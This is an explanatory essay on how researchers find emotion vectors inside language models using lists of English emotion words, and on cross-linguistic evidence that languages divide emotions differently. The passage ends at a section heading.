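# English emotion words and the discovery of emotional states inside language models

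## What it means to find an emotion inside a language model

An emotion vector is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that goes with one emotion concept, such as fear or pride. Language models, the programs behind chatbots like Claude and ChatGPT, learn to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of mostly human writing, and their developers then train them further to answer as an assistant. Predicting what people will write takes some grasp of what they feel, since an angry customer writes a different message from a contented one, so a model that predicts well probably represents emotion somehow. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic report the most extensive search for such representations in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They computed vectors for 171 English emotion words in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.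 Other researchers have since applied the approach to models whose weights are public.

Most searches for emotions inside language models begin with a list of English words. But languages divide emotions differently, and a language model may not divide them the way English does. Starting from English words could lead researchers to miss some states, draw the boundaries of others wrongly, or misname them.

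### Activations, directions and a vector for "afraid"

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this list is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers per token at each layer.

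None of those numbers has to mean anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers. The assumption that models encode high-level concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), a study of emotion vectors in open models, lists sentiment, truth and refusal among the concepts for which earlier work had found a direction.

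Take "afraid". Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write many short stories about a character who feels afraid, ran the stories back through the model, and averaged the activations. They did the same for every other word on the list and subtracted the overall average:

*v*(afraid) = mean activation over the "afraid" stories − mean activation over the stories for all emotions

Features the stories share, such as English prose, a character and a bit of plot, largely cancel out, leaving what is specific to the fear stories. The resulting vector *v* can then serve as a probe, a simple measure of how strongly a new activation *h* shows the concept. The score is the dot product *h* · *v*, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

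Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, describes a test in which a user reports having taken some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. The researchers changed only the number and read the probes just before the model's reply. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell. Since the other words stayed the same, the probe can't simply have been detecting frightening words, and something in the model had to connect the number with the harm.

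In steering, researchers add a multiple of the same vector to the model's activations as it runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and observe how the output changes. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "afraid" in a test of whether it gives in to users or stands its ground, its replies became harsher. That isn't the first thing one would predict of a frightened person, so researchers need separate evidence for a vector's label and for its effect on behaviour.

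### Word, concept, representation, state

"Afraid" is a word, and fear is the concept it names. The distinction matters when comparing languages. Persian, for example, has one word, *ænduh*, where English has "grief" and "regret" (Majid, *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*). Linguists disagree about whether such a word names two concepts or a single concept that English divides. Majid compares these cases with languages that have one term for everything from green to blue, and thinks it wrong to credit those languages with separate concepts of "green" and "blue".

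A model's representation of fear had to come from behaviour, bodily sensations and circumstances, because the instructions for the stories used to derive it forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms. It is therefore not a detector for the word. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the 171 vectors in Gemma 2 27B and checked where in ordinary documents they respond most. Even when a document contained a vector's own emotion word, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. That low figure is probably partly an artefact of looking only at peaks, because at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own.

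The representation also doesn't have to match the human concept. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the familiar name invites confirmation bias. On their account, the researchers had found a machine concept that partly overlaps with sentiment, and a new label would have made it clear that the rest was unknown. An informal experiment in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) suggests how odd the mismatch can be. The experimenters taught a small Gemma model an invented word that made it answer in a single sentence, and when they asked the model for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack".

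A state here means an internal condition that changes what the model does. A probe alone can't establish one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. They recommend treating its success as a hypothesis and testing it by intervening. Steering is one such intervention, and it is why Sofroniew and colleagues speak of "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human ones and produced partly by the model's representations of emotion concepts.

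Even a state in this sense is less lasting than a mood. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text, whether for the user, the assistant or an invented character. In another Tylenol prompt, the user says they feel great after taking 8,000 milligrams and asks for more. The "terrified" score rises while the model is still processing this happy message, although nobody in the conversation has expressed terror. Sofroniew and colleagues take the score to reflect the model's assessment of the situation. They also trained a probe to look for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing sign of one, though they acknowledge that their methods could have missed it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise holds that the strongest evidence so far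 concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

None of this work shows that a model feels anything. The experiments study representations and behaviour, whereas human emotion also involves bodies, hormones and subjective experience. The experiments' results would hold whether or not the model experiences anything.

### Two scales and two ways of searching

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from sleepy to alert. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes the circumplex model, in which each feeling combines the two. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, relaxation is pleasant and low, distress is unpleasant and high, and sluggishness is unpleasant and low. (Psychologists also call arousal "activation", which is unrelated to a model's activations.) Researchers check emotion vectors against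 these scales by testing whether the vectors line up along the same two dimensions as people's ratings of the words.

Researchers can search for emotions in a model with supervised or unsupervised methods. With a supervised method, they choose and label concepts, then look for whatever in the model corresponds to them. With an unsupervised method, they look for structure in the activations without labels and interpret it afterwards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes probing and steering as supervised, and dictionary learning, whose best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, as unsupervised. Emotion vectors are supervised because the list of words comes first. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probing can find only the concepts researchers were already looking for.

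### Omission, distortion and misnaming

Spanish speakers call the reaction to chalk squeaking on a blackboard, or a fork scraping a plate, *grima*. English has no single word for it. In *Grima*, Schweiger Gallo, Fernández-Dols and colleagues (2017) found that Spanish students rated it closer to disgust than to fear, anger, sadness or happiness, but still distinct from disgust. About half of the people asked for typical triggers of *grima* named squeaks and similar noises, while nobody in a separate group asked about triggers of disgust mentioned them. The sounds that provoke *grima* and those that provoke disgust also had different effects on heart rate, though not on skin conductance. English speakers probably have the reaction too, but none of the 171 words names it. A search that starts from those words therefore computes no *grima* vector, and would omit the reaction even if a model represented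 it distinctly.

Probes respond only to what lies in the span of their vectors, meaning every direction that can be built by adding and scaling them. Peiris (2026) observes in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the probes cannot detect any dimension at right angles to all 171 vectors. A model could change by any amount along such a dimension without changing a single score. In Gemma, the span covers at most 170 of 4,608 dimensions, one fewer than the number of vectors because subtracting the common average forces them to sum to zero. Much of the remaining space presumably carries grammar, facts and other things the model needs, and the span can still capture emotions that have no word of their own among the 171. A representation of *grima*, for example, might well lie partly inside the span and produce a faint reading on "disgusted" and "on edge".

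Distortion occurs when a word on the list has the wrong boundaries. English speakers use "disgust" for bad tastes, sources of infection, blood and injury, sexual acts they find inappropriate, and moral violations. Citing earlier work, Schweiger Gallo and colleagues report that Korean speakers apply their translation of the word only to the first three. The nearest Malayalam equivalent covers none of the five. If a model represents revulsion at rotten meat separately from revulsion at a betrayal, averaging over stories about "disgusted" characters would still produce one vector, somewhere between the two, and nothing in that vector would show that it combined them. Splitting, where several words name one state, is easier to detect. The list contains "afraid", "frightened" and "scared", and if the model treats them alike, comparing their three vectors will show that they point in almost the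 same direction.

A vector is misnamed when it responds to something real that isn't an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" vectors activate when Claude repeatedly checks its own answers in a long chain of reasoning. In one transcript, Claude writes that its final answer is 22 words, then that this is absolutely the final answer, and then checks again. The vectors may be tracking something that functions like paranoia, or they may be tracking repeated checking, which paranoid characters in stories often do. Activation scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Steering can't either, because pushing along the vector would increase both the paranoia-like state and the checking.

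Peiris hypothesises more generally that models may organise their activity around situations, such as having few options left or being observed. Emotion vectors would then partly capture these situations, because people describe them in emotional language. The argument is based on reinterpreting published results and still needs a direct test, but Peiris does identify a weakness that no choice of emotion words would fix.

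### Why English might fit anyway

All three worries depend on the model's emotion categories differing from those of English, and they may not differ much. A language model has no body or childhood, so it learned about fear mainly from text. If most of that text is English, the simplest expectation is that the model organises affect (feeling in the broad sense) roughly as English does. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the model's emotion concepts as culturally and linguistically grounded. English words would then be a good place to start.

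Hollowell has some evidence for this. Each token has a fixed vector, its embedding, before the model's first layer processes it. In Gemma, these embeddings alone reproduce much of the emotion geometry, including which emotions are neighbours and which families they form. They also give a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of valence, compared with 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model. Arousal is the exception, with its correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.67 over the same depth. A good part of the order among emotions therefore seems to be present in the model's vocabulary before it processes any context. But the word list and the prompt that produced the stories were both in English. The correlations could have come out near zero, so they do show that the model tracks distinctions English speakers make, though they can't show that it makes no others.

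Hewitt and colleagues consider a broader version of the objection, that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow. They reject it, citing two game-playing programs. AlphaGo surprised top Go players with a move in 2016, and researchers later extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. Those programs developed their ideas by playing a game better than people do. A language model has no comparable source of knowledge about grief outside human writing, so the examples are weaker evidence about emotion than about chess.

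A related objection is that English can describe in a phrase what it has no word for. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas, which is true in conversation but matters less for a probe. The story prompt has a slot for the emotion, and "the shiver you get when a fork scrapes a plate" would fit there as easily as "afraid". Researchers could therefore probe for *grima* in English, but somebody has to think of it first. That is harder for conditions that people have never been in. Anthropic reports that the "desperate" vector activates when Claude notices, deep into a coding session, that it is using up its token budget, the amount of text it has left to work with. "Desperate" is a fair name if the model treats this as another case of running out of money or time, which people have written a lot about. But if the model treats its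 budget differently, a list of human emotions in any language is unlikely to capture the difference.

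## How emotion words differ across human languages

Languages often use one word for concepts that other languages name separately, which linguists call colexification. Scientific American gives the examples of Russian *ruka*, which means both hand and arm, and English "funny", which means both odd and humorous. Colexification often arises because speakers see two things as alike, so more languages use one word for water and sea than for water and sun. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) used colexification to compare emotion words in 2,474 spoken languages from 20 families. They wanted to know whether words that dictionaries treat as equivalent, such as English "love", Turkish *sevgi* and Hungarian *szerelem*, mean the same thing.

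### Building and comparing the networks

Their database of word lists covers 2,439 concepts, of which 24 are emotions. They represented each concept as a point and joined two points with a line whenever some language had a single word for both. For example, Persian *ænduh* covers both grief and regret, while *dard*, in the Sirkhi dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers both grief and anxiety. Lines therefore join grief to regret and grief to anxiety, but not regret to anxiety. In this two-language example, each line has a weight of one because one language supports it. If a third language also used a single word for grief and regret, the weight of that line would rise to two.

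Jackson and colleagues built one such network from all the languages and then one for each family. An algorithm divided each network into communities, which are groups of concepts linked more strongly to each other than to the rest. Persian is Indo-European and Dargwa is Nakh-Daghestanian, so they belong to different family networks. If each were the only language in its family, the Indo-European network would group grief with regret and leave anxiety separate, while the Nakh-Daghestanian network would group grief with anxiety and leave regret separate.

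To compare two families, the researchers used the adjusted Rand index, or ARI. It is based on the number of pairs of concepts that both groupings put together, corrected for chance:

ARI = (shared pairs − shared pairs expected by chance) / (maximum shared pairs − shared pairs expected by chance)

The example has three possible pairs, and each grouping puts one of them together. By chance, two such groupings would share a third of a pair on average, and they can share at most one. These two share none, so the ARI is (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), or −0.5. Identical groupings score 1, and groupings that agree only as much as expected by chance score 0.

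Across all 190 pairs of real families, the average ARI for emotion was 0.09, barely above chance. Networks with few links can artificially lower this figure, so Jackson and colleagues recalculated it using only the 57 pairs of families that resembled each other more than chance would predict, and the average rose to 0.22. For colour words, the same procedure gave averages of 0.35 for all pairs and 0.41 for the restricted set. If the differences in emotion words came mainly from how dictionaries gloss words, colour words should have differed about as much.

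Some of the differences would matter to anyone writing a list of emotions. Anxiety is close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese and Khmer. Anger is close to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages, but to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in the Austronesian languages, which are spoken from Madagascar to Polynesia. Some Austronesian languages have a single word for pity and love.

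Neighbouring language families tend to have more similar emotion vocabularies, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to contact and common ancestry. The correlation between the distance separating two families and their ARI was −0.26, or −0.29 in the restricted set. Squaring these correlations shows that distance accounts for about 7 or 8 percent of the variation, so most of it has other sources, including noise in the data.

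### What the families share

The families did share a broader pattern, in which valence and arousal best predicted how emotion concepts grouped together. Jackson and colleagues had 200 online participants rate the concepts on six scales, then tested how well each scale predicted which community a concept fell into. They removed one scale at a time from the statistical model and measured how much worse the model fitted. Valence mattered most in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse, and arousal in the other six. On average, removing valence worsened the fit by 324 points and removing arousal worsened it by 209. Removing any one of the other four scales (approach or avoidance, certainty, dominance and sociality) worsened it by between 7 and 36 points.

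So languages seldom use the same word for a pleasant emotion and an unpleasant one, though they differ in which unpleasant emotions they group together. This finding is limited because the same 200 people supplied the ratings for every language family. Speakers of an Austronesian language that uses one word for pity and love may find pity more pleasant than the raters did, or love less pleasant, and the analysis cannot account for this.

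Researchers usually check emotion vectors against valence and arousal, the two dimensions on which emotion words are most similar across languages. Vectors built from Thai or Vietnamese emotion words would probably pass this check too. Passing it is therefore good evidence that a model represents affect in a broadly human way, but weak evidence that the model distinguishes fear from anxiety, or guilt from shame, in the same way English does.

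### What a shared word leaves open

English speakers call a strange engine noise "funny" without thinking it is amusing. Similarly, a Persian speaker who says *ænduh* may know whether the feeling is grief or regret. Jackson and colleagues accept that language may be an imprecise measure of experience, and they say only that their findings raise the possibility that emotional experience varies. Majid asks whether *ænduh* expresses one concept or two, and the same question applies to every line in the networks.

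The method also starts from the same 24 emotion concepts in every network. It can show that "anger" has different neighbours in different language families, but any emotion that isn't among the 24 is missing from every network. The study that best documents how much emotion words vary may therefore understate the variation, and the search for emotional states inside language models has a similar problem.

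### *Amae*, *fago* and *liget*

Ethnographers and clinicians have described some of the emotions that such a list leaves out. The Japanese psychiatrist Takeo Doi made *amae* known to English readers in *The Anatomy of Dependence*. *Amae* is the wish to be indulged by someone close, and the confidence that they will indulge you. A small child shows it by clinging to a busy parent, and an adult may show it by asking a friend for a favour that would be unreasonable from anyone else. Translating it as "dependence" makes it sound like a weakness, and "affection" leaves out the presumption. Americans still seem to recognise the situation. In a 2006 study, Niiya, Ellsworth and Yamaguchi gave Americans and Japanese stories about a friend with an inappropriate request. Both groups felt better if the friend came to them than if the friend went to somebody else.

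The anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied the word *fago* on Ifaluk, a small atoll in Micronesia, and translated it as compassion, love and sadness together. People feel *fago* for someone who is ill, in need or about to leave, and anyone who feels it is expected to look after that person. The language of Ifaluk is Austronesian, so *fago* fits the link between pity and love that Jackson and colleagues found in that language family. Lutz also described *song*, a justified anger at someone who has broken a social rule, which islanders distinguish from the irritation of being unwell or frustrated.

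The Ilongot of the Philippines use the word *liget* for a feeling that combines anger with passion and energy. The feeling drove headhunting raids and could end in chaos, but it could also make a person concentrate and work hard. Michelle Rosaldo, who lived with the Ilongot, made *liget* one of the best-known examples in the anthropology of emotion.

A search that starts from English could miss or misread these concepts in different ways. *Amae*, like *grima*, would have no vector of its own. *Fago* would probably register on several English vectors at once, which a researcher might mistake for a mixture of separate feelings. An "angry" vector might respond to *liget* in a raid but not in someone hard at work in a garden. The human evidence can't settle whether any language model represents these concepts as distinct states.

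### English as a scientific vocabulary

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued since the 1980s that psychologists mistake English words for names of human universals. Polish, her first language, has no exact equivalent of "disgust", and she asked whether Polish-speaking psychologists would have put disgust on their list of fundamental emotions. She makes the same argument about the word "emotion" itself. She proposes instead to define each emotion word using a small set of simple meanings, such as "feel", "want", "good" and "bad", that she believes every language can express. Other linguists dispute whether those meanings are universal, but definitions of this kind can still show differences between words that a one-word translation would hide.

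In 1991 the psychologist James Russell reviewed decades of ethnography and cross-cultural experiments and reached a more moderate conclusion, that cultures categorise emotions somewhat differently. English has about 2,000 words for emotions by one count, while an ethnographer found only a handful among the Chewong of Malaysia. Some languages have no general word for "emotion", and some use one word where English distinguishes anger from sadness. Russell also found much in common across cultures, especially in how people ordered emotions by pleasure and arousal. Lutz went further than Russell, arguing that the Western idea of emotion as private, natural and opposed to reason is itself a cultural product, since people on Ifaluk talk about feelings mainly as matters between people.

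Those who hold that some emotions are universal reply that people can feel an emotion their language has no word for. In Paul Ekman's view, humans evolved a small number of basic emotions, each with its own facial expression, and languages differ in how fully they name them. In his best-known work, summarised in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), he asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in various situations, such as after the death of a child. Americans accurately identified the emotions from their expressions, and the Papua New Guineans reliably identified expressions that Americans had posed. Many psychologists took this as proof that anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness have universal signals.

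More recent work in this tradition uses much longer lists. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) compared six countries and four languages and found 28 patterns of facial movement with distinct meanings. Twelve of them, including those for anger, boredom, pain and triumph, corresponded to direct translations of the same English word in every country. Another nine were either close matches or consistent in direction but not statistically significant in Ethiopia. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Participants described their feelings in English or Japanese, and the researchers found 21 dimensions of experience with considerable similarity between the cultures.

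These large studies make it hard to believe that emotion categories vary without limit. They are weaker evidence against Wierzbicka, because the facial-expression study matched its categories by translating emotion terms. If a culture has a facial expression for *amae*, raters choosing from a list of translated English terms can only label it as something else.

### Sorting faces with and without words

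Psychologists have argued for decades about how the words offered to participants affect their judgements of emotion. In most studies of facial expression, participants see a photograph and choose from a short list of emotion words. Russell criticised this practice in *Is there universal recognition of emotion from facial expression* (1994), where he also questioned the use of posed, preselected photographs and of designs in which each participant judges every expression. High agreement may reflect the words on the list as much as the face. Russell's earlier experiments had shown that when the list includes contempt, disgust and frustration but not anger, people can agree on one of those words for a face that psychologists consider angry.

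That same year, Ekman replied that Russell had misunderstood what universality means and overlooked contrary findings. He presented new data that, in his view, answered the objection to forced choice, and he called the evidence from both literate and preliterate cultures overwhelming. In *Facial expressions of emotion*, Russell described the two sides' common ground as minimal universality, the idea that people everywhere can infer something about others from their faces, though perhaps not a specific emotion.

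Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, tested how supplying emotion words affects the way people sort faces. The participants were Himba, semi-nomadic herders in remote north-western Namibia, and visitors to a science museum in Boston. Everyone sorted the same 36 photographs, in which six African American people each posed anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half of each group made as many piles as they liked, so that everyone in a pile felt the same thing. The other half first heard the words "anger", "fear", "disgust", "sadness", "happy" and "neutral", or their Herero translations, and were reminded of them while sorting. The analysis covered 54 Himba and 67 Americans.

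The Americans came close to the expected categories without the words, though they mixed sad faces with disgusted ones, and they separated all six with the words. The Himba, sorting freely, put smiling faces together and wide-eyed, "fearful" faces together, and had a mostly neutral group, but they mixed anger, sadness and disgust. When they heard the words, they kept smiling and wide-eyed faces apart from the rest and put more of the negative faces in the neutral group, but still didn't form the six categories.

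After sorting freely, Americans described their piles with an average of 4.5 specific emotion words each, while the Himba used 0.8. The Himba more often named actions, such as laughing or looking at something, averaging 2.4 action labels to the Americans' 0.8. Actions also predicted how the Himba had arranged the faces, and adding emotion ratings didn't significantly improve the prediction. Among the Himba who had heard the emotion words, however, emotion ratings helped explain only one of the three dimensions along which they had sorted.

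Gendron and colleagues conclude that emotion concepts shape what people see in a face, but the support for this varies with the measure. On a simple score of how often participants grouped together faces meant to show the same expression, the Americans got 67 percent and the Himba 50 percent. Supplying emotion words raised the score across both groups only from 54 to 59 percent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect is clearer when the researchers group the sorts into clusters, but they chose six clusters partly because the photographs showed six expressions, so their own expectations influenced even the analysis of free sorting.

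Actors posed the photographs to fit Western categories, so the Himba may find them less meaningful. The Herero translations may also be recent borrowings that people seldom use. The smiling faces were the only pleasant ones in the set, so the Himba could have separated them by valence alone, without recognising happiness.

A parallel dispute concerns voices. Sauter, Eisner, Ekman and Scott reported in 2010 that the Himba could match emotional sounds, such as cries, to short stories about emotions. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, ran a similar experiment and found that Himba listeners could tell pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones but couldn't identify specific emotions. Sauter and colleagues replied that a reanalysis of their own data ruled out the possibility that listeners had only been telling pleasant sounds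 from unpleasant ones. They also thought the new experiment had not ensured that participants understood the stories. In the 2010 study, participants listened to each story until they could explain the intended emotion in their own words.

Gendron, Roberson and Barrett (2015) saw that check as the problem. Participants who have to explain a story in the expected way before continuing may be learning the Western category during the experiment. Both sides have a point. Without a check, a wrong answer might only mean that someone misunderstood the story, but a check that accepts only the Western interpretation can't reveal a different one. Gendron and co-authors conclude more generally that forced choice is suited to confirming a hypothesis and free labelling to discovery.

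Later evidence from small-scale societies has mostly supported Gendron. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little sign of universal emotion perception. In a 2018 review with Crivelli and Barrett, Gendron proposed that people may share concepts of affect, such as pleasure and displeasure, without sharing concepts such as fear. Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern in word lists.

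The American results are more relevant to language models. Boston museum visitors already had the concepts of sadness and disgust, yet as a group they separated sad faces from disgusted ones only after hearing the words. A researcher who searches a model's activations using the labels "sad" and "disgusted" will also get two vectors, whether or not the model would have made that division without the labels. The comparison is imperfect because the words changed how the visitors sorted the faces, while labeling a probe doesn't change the model. In both cases, though, a clear separation found with supplied labels is poor evidence of what would have emerged without them.

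### English beside Polish, French and Korean

Differences also appear between languages whose speakers have far more in common than the Himba and Bostonians do. In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) compared English, Polish and French using word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts they appear in. They used existing human ratings of words for valence, arousal and, in English and Polish only, dominance (the sense of being in control). For each language, they found the direction in the embedding space along which each rating rises, much as a researcher might build a probe for valence.

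Directions in two separate spaces aren't comparable, so Sikora and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had rotated into a common space. They then measured the cosine between the directions for each pair of languages. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the 95 percent intervals:

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
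|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | no French ratings |

Every pair agrees far more than chance would predict. Sikora and colleagues describe valence as mostly shared and arousal as more variable, but only the comparison of English and Polish clearly supports this. For Polish and French, the intervals for valence and arousal are almost the same. The French figures may be lower partly because the analysis used 993 French words, compared with 13,541 English ones, and a direction estimated from fewer words is less precise.

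To find where the languages differ, Sikora and colleagues looked for words near the difference between two languages' directions. For arousal, the Polish side had words about killing and illness, while the English side had words about art, decoration and sightseeing. In the comparison between French and English, the French side had words for family members and longing. The researchers warn against reading national character into these results, because some of the groups consist of Polish place names or Québécois surnames. One English group in the valence comparison includes "indeffed" and "unblocked", which Wikipedia editors use when discussing bans. Researchers who name directions in a language model after the nearest words also risk reading too much into those words.

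Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips, in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation* (2025), asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate how similar pairs of emotions are, from 0 to 100, using 57 emotion concepts. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72, and in both languages pleasant and unpleasant emotions formed separate clusters. Kwon and colleagues calculate that 48 percent of the variance is unshared and treat it as a sign of language-specific patterns. Some of it must be noise, since each of the 1,596 pairs received only about 15 ratings per language.

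English speakers rated guilt and shame as more similar than Korean speakers did, and likewise awe and joy. "Unhappiness" was close in meaning to despair and hopelessness in English, but to anger and exasperation in Korean. Korean speakers also gave moderate similarity ratings to pairs such as envy and relaxedness, or boredom and horror, which English speakers rated as dissimilar. A habit of avoiding the bottom of the scale could produce that pattern even if both groups understood the emotions the same way, but it couldn't easily explain the difference in "unhappiness". Kwon and colleagues gave the same task to two language models, whose answers were closer to the English speakers' even when the prompts were in Korean.

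The 57 concepts came from an earlier English study. Twenty-five bilingual translators independently translated them into Korean and agreed on average only 66.5 percent of the time, so four more experts settled the final list. Because the list started from English concepts, it could not include Korean concepts that have no English equivalent. Kwon and colleagues plan to add emotions found only in Korean culture.

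## How a list of English words becomes a set of emotion vectors

The comparison of English and Korean speakers started with 57 English emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 English words, which they describe simply as diverse, and every vector they computed depends on that list.

### The 171 words

The list runs from "afraid" to "worthless" and has several words for some emotions. Fear is covered by "afraid", "frightened", "scared", "terrified" and "panicked", and anger by "angry", "enraged", "furious", "irate", "mad" and "outraged". The list also includes words for bodily conditions ("sleepy", "sluggish"), character traits ("docile", "greedy") and a person's circumstances ("safe", "stuck", "trapped"), which aren't emotions in the everyday sense.

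When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the finished vectors into ten groups by similarity, the largest group, which Claude named "Fear and Overwhelm", had 41 members. "Hostile Anger" had 25, "Peaceful Contentment" nine and "Playful Amusement" only two. The fear group also includes words such as "amazed", "disgusted" and "embarrassed", but unpleasant words do outnumber pleasant ones overall. Hollowell checked whether this tilt came from the list or the model, using the 161 words that have human valence ratings. Based on the ratings alone, 101 of those words should have fallen on the unpleasant side in Gemma, but only 88 did, so the tilt comes from the list.

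The list also omits some English emotion words, such as "disappointed" and "curious". When the researchers asked Claude how it felt, without any steering, the answer they printed began by saying that it felt "engaged and attentive", neither of which is on the list. A model's self-description is weak evidence about its internal activity, and "alert" and "eager" may partly overlap with them in meaning. Still, someone listing the states an AI assistant might be in, rather than human emotions, would probably have thought of "attentive" before "grief-stricken".

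### The stories

For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 overall. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, but the feeling still had to be clear to a reader.

The topics are everyday situations, such as a neighbour wanting to put up a fence, a student missing out on a scholarship, or a childhood bully sending a friend request. In more than half, somebody finds, learns or discovers something. Most concern homes, jobs, schools and families, and the yard sales and high school reunions suggest the United States. None has an AI as a character. Using the same 100 topics for every emotion is a good precaution because it stops the "sad" vector from simply representing funerals, or the "proud" vector graduations. But it also limits every emotion to the same settings. No topic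 involves rotten food or an open wound, so the stories about "disgusted" characters probably lean towards moral disgust at liars and plagiarists.

Claude seems to have followed the ban on the emotion word more strictly than the ban on synonyms. One of the sample "happy" stories describes a laugh as "delighted", and a "calm" story mentions a "relaxed" posture, though both words are also on the list. The samples also repeat gestures. In four of the sixty stories that Sofroniew and colleagues print, a character wipes sweaty palms on jeans. Two of those stories were written for "nervous", one for "guilty" and one for "desperate". The researchers acknowledge, in a passage that Hollowell quotes, that probes made this way "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

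Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of thirty emotions and were satisfied that the stories matched their labels. Hollowell had Claude write a new set of 205,200 stories from the same prompt and hand-coded 300 of them. Of those, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, and none used its own emotion word. One of the two failures was a "perplexed" story that came out as guilt. But this kind of check only tests whether an English label fits. A Persian reader might say that the "regretful" and "grief-stricken" stories are all about one emotion, *ænduh*, and the coding could not record that.

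### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way up. Write *h*ₜ for the activation at token *t* of a story *s* that is *T* tokens long. The calculation has four steps:

1. *a*(*s*) = mean of *h*ₜ over *t* = 50, 51, …, *T*
2. *m*(*e*) = mean of *a*(*s*) over the 1,200 stories for emotion *e*
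3. *d*(*e*) = *m*(*e*) − mean of *m* over all 171 emotions
4. *v*(*e*) = *d*(*e*) − Σₖ (*d*(*e*) · *p*ₖ) *p*ₖ

Step 1 skips the first 49 tokens because a reader may not yet be able to tell what the character feels. Steps 2 and 3 are the averaging and subtraction already described for "afraid". Step 4 is meant to remove the influence of things unrelated to emotion, which the researchers had noticed could change the scores. For this step, they had Claude write dialogues with no emotional content, in which a person asks an AI assistant for help with code, facts or office work. The prompt rules out even pleasantries such as "Great question!".

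They found the principal components of the model's activations on the dialogues, which are the directions along which those activations vary most, ranked from most variation to least. They kept just enough of the top components to account for 50 percent of the variance. These are the *p*ₖ in the formula, each with a length of 1. Step 4 subtracts the part of the emotion vector that lies along each of them. If *d* were (3, 4) and the only neutral component were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* rebuilds the vectors on a smaller scale with the same formula, using nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral texts.

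Steps 3 and 4 both discard information. Step 3 removes what the whole collection shares, such as features of English prose, along with any feeling that ran through all of it. Mild surprise may be one, since so many of the topics involve a discovery. Step 4 removes the main ways in which neutral conversations with an assistant differ from each other. If a model had some condition of its own that people have no word for, and it rose and fell during routine work, the neutral dialogues would be a natural place for it to appear. Step 4 would then delete part of it from every vector. That is speculation, and Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without step 4. The step isn't trivial, though, since Hollowell found that it removed 18 percent of the variance among the vectors in Gemma.

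### Testing the vectors on unnamed emotions

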